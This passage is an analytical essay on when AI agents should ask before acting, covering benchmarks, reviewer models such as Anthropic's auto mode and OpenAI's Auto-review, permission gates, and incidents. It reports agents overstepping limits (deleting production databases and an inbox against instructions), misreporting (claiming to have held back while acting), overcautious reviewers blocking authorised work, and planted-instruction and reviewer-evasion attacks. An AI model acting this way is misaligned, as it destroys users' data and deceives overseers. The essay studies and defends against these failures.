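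Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other is the same except for a single change that makes the action wrong, such as a missing detail or a contradiction between two records, so the agent should refuse or ask. A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. The models succeeded in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but held back in only 59.1% of the tasks they should not have carried out. They were about as restrained when an action would change something, such as sending an email (a judge classified 63.0% of their replies as refusals), as when the task was only to report information (62.0%).

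In many of the failures, the agent had the information it needed. In tasks where the problem emerged along the way, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool's reply in 74% of the failed runs and continued anyway. In 115 runs, the agent either took the action but said it had held back or, in a few tasks that involved no such action, delivered the work while appearing to decline. Such messages give users no reason to look for damage.

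### How "no need to check with me" becomes a permanent rule

Maes and Kozierok hoped users would give an agent more freedom as it learned their preferences. Many current assistants can save notes about a user and load them in later conversations. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested what these assistants learn from a casual remark.

The agent first worked on a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future use. In one note, it wrote that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said.

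The researchers then loaded the notes into new conversations with much more serious tasks. In one, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. An action counted as unsafe if the agent took it without asking the user or making a check that would have revealed a problem. Without notes, agents acted unsafely in under 1% of runs. With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%.

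The notes came only from coding tasks, but they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding ones. The notes also made the agents skip safety checks they could have run without interrupting the user, who had asked only for fewer interruptions.

An assistant should ask when a question prevents more loss, on average, than the interruption causes. Suppose an interruption counts as a loss of 1, and the assistant is 95% sure about each of two actions. If wrongly moving a file to the trash is a loss of 5, asking first prevents an average loss of 0.25, so the user is right to find the question annoying. If wrongly sending an outside email is a loss of 1,000, asking first prevents an average loss of 50. "Stop asking me" is therefore good evidence that the user doesn't need to be asked about the file, but almost no evidence about the email.

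Maes and Kozierok's agent kept separate thresholds for each type of action, which would have limited the damage. A present-day assistant could also record the occasion in its memory, for instance "no confirmation needed for deleting old to-do files." This would help but might not be enough. When Liang and colleagues gave the agents the original conversation instead of a note, the two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs.

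The experiment mostly covers one company's models, in scenarios the researchers designed to bring out harm. It doesn't measure how often users lose money this way, but it shows that an assistant can get worse at judging when to ask because it is trying to learn what its user wants.

### Whether training will close the gap

Supporters can reply that these are the failings of particular models, and that developers will train them away. There is some evidence for this. In OpenAI's own tests, the GPT-5.6 models came close to the top score for following the company's confirmation policy on high-stakes messages. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the four models exceeded their authority at rates ranging from 15.4% to 23.7%, so some developers seem to have found better methods than others. One of the 17 models in AgentAbstain, Claude Opus 4.7, scored higher on holding back (79.0%) than on completing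 tasks (76.5%), so the bias towards action is not inevitable.

OpenAI's scores come from models with a confirmation policy in their instructions, though, and DelegationBench suggests that clear policies are the easy part.

Progress on holding back, the harder part, has been uneven. Liu and colleagues report that newer Claude models improved at it by 13 percentage points and newer Gemini models by 22, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at holding back. The gains may partly reflect model size, because the Claude models range from the small Haiku 4.5 to the large Opus 4.7, and the Gemini models from Flash to Pro. OpenAI's models allow a closer comparison. In pairs where the model completed the task it was supposed to complete, GPT-5 correctly held back on the other task 66.5% of the time, and the later GPT-5.5 did so 59.8% of the time.

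A newer model also did worse in one part of the memory experiment. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, it acted unsafely in 33% of runs without notes. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, almost never acted unsafely in runs without notes across the whole experiment.

Still, this doesn't prove that training will fail. The models in AgentAbstain date from May 2026 or earlier, and few developers could have trained against benchmarks this recent. A company might close much of the gap between judging and acting if it rewarded its agents for asking at the right moment while using tools, as well as for making good judgments.

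Training can't supply a fact the user never mentioned, such as whether the three lawyers could learn of one another. At best, the assistant would notice that the fact was missing and ask. People also disagree about when an assistant should ask. In DelegationBench, 70 of the 149 majority labels came from two-to-one votes, so an assistant that satisfied two of the students would often have annoyed or alarmed the third.

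That disagreement is a reason to let users set the thresholds themselves, as Maes and Kozierok did, and to have a separate threshold for each type of action. An assistant could then decide for itself when to move something to the trash, where 80% confidence is enough because a mistake takes a few seconds to fix. For email to outsiders, nobody has shown that any assistant's confidence is accurate to one part in 1,000, so the user's threshold should be too high for the assistant to reach, which means it will always ask before sending.

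## The case for a second model that reviews each action

In DelegationBench, all ten models were more willing to ask for permission when judging a proposed action than when carrying out the task. This suggests splitting the work between two models. One does the task, and a reviewer model reads each proposed action and passes or blocks it before the harness runs it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, a post by OpenAI researchers (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), argues that an agent optimised to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. A separate reviewer does not face the same pressure because it has no task to finish. The post adds that a separate reviewer is easier to evaluate, monitor and improve.

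A person who has approved forty harmless emails may approve the next one without reading it, while a reviewing model applies the same instructions to every email. The model can also check the assistant's actions overnight, when a confirmation step would delay the work until someone could approve it.

### What auto mode reviews

Anthropic introduced a reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes it as a middle option between approving every command by hand and turning off all checks.

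Many actions never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic's engineering post of the same month, the assistant can read and search files without review, because this changes nothing. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, since a programmer can inspect and reverse them with version control. Review is also skipped for any action that matches a narrow rule the user has written, such as one that allows a code formatter to run. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

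The reviewer checks everything else, including operating system commands, changes outside the project and calls to outside services, such as a call to send an email.

### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. The harness removes the assistant's own prose so that the assistant can't sway the reviewer by claiming, for instance, that the user has implicitly approved the action. (Similarly confident prose misled Advani's model judges about finished tasks.) The harness also removes tool results because they could contain an attacker's hidden instructions.

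Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. The reviewer was worse at recognising overeager actions when it also received the assistant's prose and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

If the assistant cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, a reviewer that doesn't see the tool results can't determine whether the assistant looked it up or invented it. The same would apply to an email address that the assistant found in the user's contacts.

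### A quick pass and a slow one

On the first pass, the reviewer answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it does not object, the action runs. Otherwise, the reviewer rereads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions need only the first pass, which keeps the delay and the cost low.

Anthropic tested the system on real tool calls by its employees, on real overeager actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

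| | Ordinary actions blocked (n = 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (n = 52) | Artificial leaks missed (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass reviews only actions the first pass has flagged, so it can release them but can't catch any the first pass missed. It removes most of the needless blocks but also lets some dangerous actions through.

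### Authorised or merely useful

The reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. Its instructions are to treat everything the assistant chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't give permission to fix anything. Anthropic's documentation uses the example of a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A user authorises one by saying "force-push this branch", but not by saying "clean up the repo".

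The distinction matters most for overeager assistants. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. That would have shared the report, but nobody had agreed to make it public. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

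When the reviewer blocks an action, the harness gives the assistant the reason and tells it to find a safer way without trying to get around the refusal. The assistant can often then continue without the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the assistant and goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no screen on which to ask, the harness ends the program.

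### 500 actions a day

An assistant that takes 500 ordinary actions a day, all of them reviewed, would run into about two needless blocks:

500 × 0.004 = 2

With the first pass alone, it would run into more than 40. Two are tolerable if each requires only one retry, and at that rate a session would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 actions.

Needless blocks probably come in clusters. By default, the reviewer treats only the current project and the places where its code is stored as trusted. If a company keeps its files on any other server, the assistant could be blocked three times in a row within a minute, after which the user has to approve actions by hand again. Anthropic advises users to describe their trusted services in plain English, and this description becomes part of the reviewer's instructions.

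The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%, because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It is also a share of overeager actions only, so the number missed per day depends on how common those actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager (an invented figure). At 500 actions a day, the reviewer would miss one about every 12 days. In the same period it would block about 29 actions, about 24 of them needlessly. A user who saw that most blocks were mistakes might start overriding them out of habit.

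### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified that the command would delete something or overwrite shared history, but misjudged whether the user had permitted it. It treated one user's vague request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as consent to a force-push, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

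Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for people who approve every action carefully.

An outside test also found auto mode weakest on vague requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits inside the project, which skip review. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did check, it still missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones.

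Ji and colleagues say their test measures a different workload and doesn't contradict the 17% figure. They chose the requests to be difficult, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since April. But the request to email three lawyers was exactly this type, with a clear goal and a detail left unspecified.

### Changes since March

By August 2026, Anthropic had added rules that the reviewer always enforces, even against a direct order from the user. One such rule blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own rules.

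The reviewer also receives more information. Before the assistant uploads code or proposes a change, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine for one destination can be a leak at another. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the reviewer receives details of that work.

Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, attacked the reviewer before and after it received this kind of context. Anthropic reports that the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Because these were deliberate attacks, the 7% is weak evidence of how often the reviewer would miss honest mistakes.

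Evidence from ordinary use is more relevant but harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and people doing risky work may prefer to approve by hand. Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment, in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 human testers did.

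Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's guide to Claude for Chrome describes a similar check in the browser. If that check keeps blocking actions, it also goes back to asking the user. The reviewer therefore now checks many actions unrelated to code, but the published error rates come only from Claude Code.

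### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a comparable reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex acts without review inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its access to the internet. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it requests permission. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second Codex agent answers the request in place of the user. This agent also reviews calls to connected apps that would otherwise need the user's approval.

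Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. A user approving by hand would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more text than Anthropic's. It gets the assistant's messages to the user and the tool results, but not the assistant's private reasoning. It can also look up missing facts as long as it changes nothing, so it could find out where "job abc123" came from. Anthropic's reviewer performed worse when given the additional text, so how much text a reviewer should receive may depend on the model and its instructions.

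A refusal works much as it does in auto mode. Codex has to find a substantially safer way or ask the user, and the harness ends the turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users waive the rule behind the refusal.

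In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. Its 9.7% miss rate is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because the two companies used different test cases and Anthropic's came from real sessions. OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security and never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

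### Holding up authorised work

If a reviewer blocks too many actions, users go back to approving each one by hand or turn the checks off. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests for excessive blocking with 106 workplace scenarios, many based on public scandals. Each describes a request, a proposed action and the available evidence, and the model must let the action proceed or hold it for a person. The correct answer was to proceed in 56 scenarios and to hold in 50.

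Serdar and Mertayak tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The models held 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed, but missed only 1.0% of those they should have held.

They judged 98.5% of the scenarios based on known scandals correctly, but only 63.8% of those in which the action resembled a scandal but the evidence had cleared it. In one scenario, an agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices based on a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held the notices. In the matching scenario, the agent is about to send one notice to one person, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the facts and the procedure. 24 of the 30 combinations still held the notice.

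The exact rate depends on disputable choices. The 28.1% is based on the benchmark's own answer key. It rises to 41.1% under the majority view of three human raters, and falls to 19.4% without 17 scenarios in which the test software had added its own risk warning. All the models were also told to ask when an action was risky, for instance because it was external, sensitive or costly. A debt notice is all three, however well someone has checked it. With different instructions, the models might have held fewer actions.

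Supporters of reviewers can point to the much lower rates of needless blocks in actual use, 0.4% for auto mode and at most 0.9% for Auto-review. Most of what a coding agent does is routine, and few of its commands look like something that once went wrong. After a needless block, the agent can also usually retry without losing the whole task. This is a good argument for reviewers in programming, but a weaker one for an assistant that handles invoices, job applications or complaints, where more of the ordinary work resembles past wrongdoing.

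A larger model or longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a better reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, got the best score in SteerBench-Work, 92.8%, at its minimal reasoning setting. At its high setting, it scored 83.4%. The models tested date from June 2026 or earlier.

### Shared blind spots

A second model helps most when it makes mistakes on different cases from the first. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of its emails wrong and the reviewer misses 17% of those. Then 0.85% of all emails are wrong and still get sent. But if both models misjudge the same emails, the figure stays close to 5%. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own models as reviewers, so the assistant and reviewer could make similar mistakes because of similar training.

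The 17% already reflects some of this overlap, because Anthropic measured it on actions that Claude had attempted, and the reviewer still caught most of them. But the test included an action only if a person had refused or flagged it, so it left out mistakes that neither Claude nor any employee recognised. Those are the mistakes a similar model would be most likely to miss.

A reviewer model from another company may not solve the problem. In one SteerBench-Work scenario, an agent proposes to raise a customer's credit limit after signed fairness checks. All 30 combinations, with models from five developers, held the action, although the expected answer was to proceed. Serdar and Mertayak concede that the scenario may leave some ordinary business conditions unstated, so holding the action may be defensible. Even so, the models' agreement suggests that one might not catch another's mistakes.

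Sometimes the reviewer's judgement is sound but it lacks a fact it needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another a faulty build script makes it delete the source code as well. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

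Their remedy is to run the command first in a sealed copy of the project, report what changed to the reviewer, and restore the copy if the reviewer objects. They tried this on 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode's usual reviewer and in 6.9% with the trial run. Both setups used the same models, neither from Anthropic, so the figures compare the two designs and don't measure Anthropic's own product.

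Harm fell by about the same amount whether the reviewer saw an action's observed effects or only a model's prediction of them. But with predicted effects, the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the same tasks, compared with 1.0% with observed effects.

### From commands to the three lawyers

Nobody can test an email in a sealed copy of the system, because the effect that matters is on the recipient. Similarly, Wu and colleagues cut their test environment off from the internet because restoring the copy can't recall anything that has left it. But a reviewer can see more in an email than in a command, because the call to send_email contains every recipient and every word.

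In the lawyers' case, a reviewer built like auto mode would probably have approved the email, because the user's request seems to authorise it. The reviewer would have read the request for quotes and a tool call with three addresses in the "to" line. The user had asked for an email to these three people, and its text contained no secrets. Auto mode's standard rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and interfering with other people's work or shared systems. A strict reviewer might have counted revealing the lawyers' names to one another as a leak. This is a prediction from the published rules, and no one has published a test of it.

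The limited evidence on messages suggests the same. The models in DelegationBench hardly changed their decisions when other people would see the result. Unsafe approvals were rare in SteerBench-Work, but the main one involved a calendar invitation, which also goes to other people.

A better rule could change the outcome. Auto mode accepts rules in ordinary language, so a company could write "Do not put people from different firms in one email unless the user has agreed to it." The reviewer would block the call and give its reason, and the assistant could then send three separate emails without interrupting the user, which a confirmation step can't avoid. A mail provider that learns of the problem once can protect every customer with such a rule.

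Some companies that rely on auto mode for code don't trust it with messages. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's site, draws on interviews with engineers at three of them. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, uses auto mode in every session but has set it not to approve emails or Slack messages. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses it for all his coding but switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's work for him, and he reads each review before it goes out.

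## The case for limits the assistant cannot override

When auto mode's reviewer let a dangerous command through, it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A permission gate doesn't depend on that judgement, because it is a rule in the harness or the connected service that allows, refuses or holds an action whatever the model decides. If an assistant's account can't send email, no message goes out even if the model wrongly infers that the user wants one sent.

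A rule in the prompt is weaker than a gate, because the model weighs the rule against everything else in the conversation. Models usually obey clear rules. But suppose a model handles ten emails a day and follows "Never send an email without asking" 99% of the time. It will break the rule about once every ten days, and nobody can predict on which email. A gate can have gaps too, but it fails the same way every time, so a programmer who finds a gap can close it.

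### Two instructions that did not hold

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, but the agent still deleted the production database, which held the real data. The freeze existed only as text, and the agent had the same access to the database as before. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones.

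In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent managing her email to "confirm before acting". It started deleting her inbox, and she had to switch off her Mac to stop it, according to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW. Yue had earlier tested the agent on a dummy inbox. She said her real inbox was so large that the agent lost her instruction.

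This appears to have happened when the harness compressed the conversation. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many harnesses replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary. If the summary omits "confirm before acting", the model can no longer follow that instruction. A rule in the harness that held every deletion for confirmation would still have applied, because it isn't part of the conversation.

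### Two agents with too much access

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent hit a credentials problem during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

To do this, the agent used an access token, a code that proves to a service that a program has permission to act. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on its internet domains. Its founder, Jer Crane, said the company would never have stored the token had it known it could also delete production data (quoted in gu-log, *9 Seconds to Wipe Production*, 2026). Railway, the company hosting the database, carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The backups were in the same volume, so the command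 deleted them too. Crane later said the lost data had been recovered.

PocketOS's agent also had a written rule. After the deletion, it quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the deletion was a request to Railway, so the rule didn't literally cover it. The agent still wrote that it had violated its principles, but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence of why it acted. The token's permissions are a better explanation for the damage, because Railway would have refused the request if the token had covered only domains.

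Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused a December 2025 interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The newspaper reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It also called the newspaper's report of a second incident "entirely false".

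An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". The two sides disagree about whom to blame, but Amazon's version is, if anything, the better argument for permission gates, because nobody had noticed how much the role allowed until something went wrong. Amazon also responded by adding a gate, which requires a second person to review access to production systems.

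In all four cases, a service could have refused a whole class of commands. Email is harder to limit this way because harmful and harmless messages use the same command.

### Limits on recipients, amounts and time

The simplest gate is a list of rules, each marked allow, ask or deny. The harness checks every tool call against the list before running it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes such a program, which sits between an agent and its tools. If several rules match a call, the strictest one applies, and if none matches, the user decides.

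A rule can cover a whole tool, such as send_email, or depend on the recipient or amount in a particular call. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically include permission to send from it. She cites an investor who asked the assistant Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee.

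No single limit would have prevented all the mistakes described so far:

| Limit | What it would probably have stopped | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An account that can save drafts but not send | The email that Instinct sent for Katie Jacobs Stanton | An error the user overlooks before sending the draft |
| A list of approved recipients | The email to Rob Pike | A bad email to someone on the list |
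| A cap of 20 emails a day | Most of the AI Village agents' hundreds of emails | The first 20 |
| A spending cap of $0 | Operator's $31 egg order | A booking that is free until the user cancels |
| A token for domains only | The deletion at PocketOS | A harmful change to a domain |
| A second person's sign-off | Possibly the Cost Explorer interruption | An error both people overlook |

Where a limit is set determines what it covers. The agent that wrote to Pike opened Gmail in a browser and clicked Send, so a rule about the send_email tool would not have affected it. A limit in the mail account covers every way of sending, but services don't always offer one narrow enough. Gmail, for instance, has long combined drafting and sending in a single permission, so an app that can manage a user's drafts can also send them. Designers who want a draft-only limit there have to build it into the software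 between the model and Gmail.

Banks have the same problem. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program access to another, grants permission for transfers in general when the user may only want to send $100 to Bob. They propose that a request authorise only the specific operations it implies.

A short-lived credential applies this idea to a single task. The system works out what access the task needs, issues a token for only that access, and cancels it when the task ends. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this protection doesn't weaken as models become more capable, because an agent can't use a credential that doesn't exist, however well it reasons.

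A credential limited to one task would have protected PocketOS, but it would not have helped with the lawyers. The narrowest reasonable permission in their case would have allowed one email to those three addresses, and the July email stayed within that limit.

### A rule set for the three lawyers

Stopping that email takes a rule about who sees whom. Here is a small rule set for an email assistant, enforced by the harness:

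```text
1  allow  search_mail, read_mail, create_draft
2  deny   delete_forever
3  allow  send_email  if every recipient is on the approved list
4  ask    send_email  if any recipient is not on the approved list
5  deny   send_email  if To and Cc include two or more
                      outside organisations
6  deny   send_email  after 20 emails in one day
7  ask    any call not covered above

If several rules match, deny beats ask, and ask beats allow.
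```

The user asks for quotes from three lawyers, and the model writes one send_email call with all three addresses in the "to" line. None of the lawyers is on the approved list, so under rule 4 the harness should ask. The harness also compares the part of each address after the @ sign and finds three outside organisations, so under rule 5 it should deny the call. Denying takes priority over asking, so the harness doesn't run the call. It sends the model a message explaining that the recipients would see one another's addresses and that it should write to them separately.

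The model then writes three calls with one address each. Rule 5 no longer applies, but rule 4 does, so the user sees three approval screens. If the user approves them, each lawyer gets an email that doesn't reveal the others, even if neither the model nor the user detected the problem.

Small changes to the case defeat the rule. If all three lawyers used Gmail addresses, the harness would count only one outside organisation and let the call through to rule 4. The programmer could count every Gmail address as a separate organisation, but then the assistant couldn't invite three friends to dinner in one email. And if the model wrote "I am also asking Ms Lind and Mr Okoro" in the text, rule 5 wouldn't catch it, because it doesn't check the text.

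Changing Rule 5 from "deny" to "ask" would let the dinner invitation through, but the lawyers' privacy would again depend on the user reading the screen.

### Why an application should not trust a tool's label

Rule 2 works only if its author knows that delete_forever is the tool that deletes mail permanently. An assistant may connect to dozens of services with hundreds of tools, so the rule's author may have to rely on the Model Context Protocol's labels. The protocol's current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the project plans the next for March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). An honest developer might label send_email like this:

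```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": false,
  "idempotentHint": false,
  "openWorldHint": true
}
```

The send_email tool counts as non-destructive because it only adds a message. It isn't idempotent, since calling it twice sends two emails. The last label marks it as reaching outsiders. If a developer leaves the labels out, all four default to the riskiest value, including destructive, so an unlabelled send_email looks more dangerous than an accurately labelled one.

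Under the specification, applications must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a server (the program that offers the tools) that is trusted. The developer writes the labels and nobody has to check them, so a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. According to Model Context Protocol, protocol co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked during the project's debate over the labels how an application could use information it can't trust. One cautious approach is to let labels from unknown servers only add checks, so that a "destructive" label would trigger a question but a "read-only" label would not remove one.

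*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to tools. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary tool call. In 39 of the 41, the "destructive" label did not affect whether the user was asked for approval. One exception was the command-line version of Codex, which skips approval only for tools labelled non-destructive and either read-only or closed to outside systems. It would ask about the honestly labelled send_email, because that tool reaches outside systems.

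The servers seldom require confirmation themselves. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories, Yao and colleagues estimated that 90% of destructive tools, which they define to include tools that send messages, have no server-side confirmation. Some developers deliberately leave confirmation to the client application. One mapping server skips it by default because, its developer writes, client applications "gate destructive tool calls themselves".

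Other tools require the call to contain "confirm": true. This is a weak safeguard because the model can write those words itself. In tests, a planted instruction told agents to delete a note. When the instruction didn't mention the confirmation, agents often supplied it anyway, and 127 of 169 attempted deletions succeeded.

Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the model could use the tool without human approval. If every application asked the user before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, that figure would fall to 5.4%. However, applications would also ask more often about tools that looked risky but turned out not to be destructive. For those tools, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

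### Who should write the rules

Users know best what they want to permit, but writing rules takes effort. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for user permissions and found three common aims: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software. None of the systems fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The researchers also found no way to withdraw a session's access to a folder within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's commercial desktop agent.

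Yan tested what happens when people without a software background write their own rules. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They blocked 39.6% of the excessive actions, while people who approved or rejected every action blocked 59.6%. The rule writers created only 16 "never" rules, but these blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered. Most of the excessive actions that went through did so because a participant approved them. The comparison is not fully randomised, since Yan later recruited extra people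 only for the group that wrote rules.

A model could write the rules instead. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 programming tasks. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. For each task, a model listed which files an agent could read, change or run, and the researchers compared the list with one that people had reviewed. Leading models often left out access that the task needed while granting access that it didn't, sometimes to sensitive files.

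Longer reasoning did not fix this. It made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, either too generous or too strict. Splitting the job into two steps helped. The model first worked through the task and listed everything it might need, then checked each entry and removed what it couldn't justify. This made attacks less successful against every model tested and improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict.

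The instruction to grant "only what is needed" doesn't always determine which permissions to grant, so even a perfect rule writer would sometimes have to choose. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for the smallest set of permissions that would be enough for each task in Google's and Microsoft's published tables. About 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had more than one smallest set, each allowing different operations, compared with 3.2% of Google's tasks.

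Users and models can also share permission decisions. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built six permission assistants that divide these decisions differently between the user and the software, and tested them with three kinds of simulated user. User input strengthened privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the user's effort, but no design was best in every situation.

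One of the six turns a single decision into a broader rule, and the simulations showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. Brigham and colleagues give the example of someone who emails to ask for the details of a family reunion. The user may be the only one who knows whether this person is a relative. If the user lets the assistant send the address to an aunt, the assistant shouldn't conclude that it can send it to anyone who claims to be family.

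### What a fixed rule cannot know

The reunion illustrates the main objection to fixed rules, which is that they can check a recipient or a sum but not why the user wants the action.

More specific rules help somewhat. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that permissions specify people as well as resources, since access to a shared calendar doesn't give anyone authority to cancel another person's meeting. A rule that an agent may change only its own user's bookings would have protected the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list. But the booking system's designer would have had to think of that rule beforehand, just as someone has to think of rule 5 before the lawyers' email.

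A gate can also fail if it relies on false information. *Janus* (2026), which is unrelated to the permission study of the same name, describes a payment system that checked each payment against the user's mandate, using details declared by the model. In two tests, the system refused all 41 payments that the model declared to be over the mandate, but made seven for which the model had understated the request. The check was reliable, but its information came from the model it was supposed to limit. A bank's own cap avoids this problem because the bank sees the actual amount.

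Another objection is that rules need upkeep, since an approved list goes out of date whenever the user hires a lawyer or a colleague changes jobs. Strict rules also make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions modelled on those of real companies. Under the strictest, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167.3%. When a rule made a task impossible or difficult, agents tended to keep working until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. A refusal should therefore include what the agent may do instead, as the message from rule 5 does.

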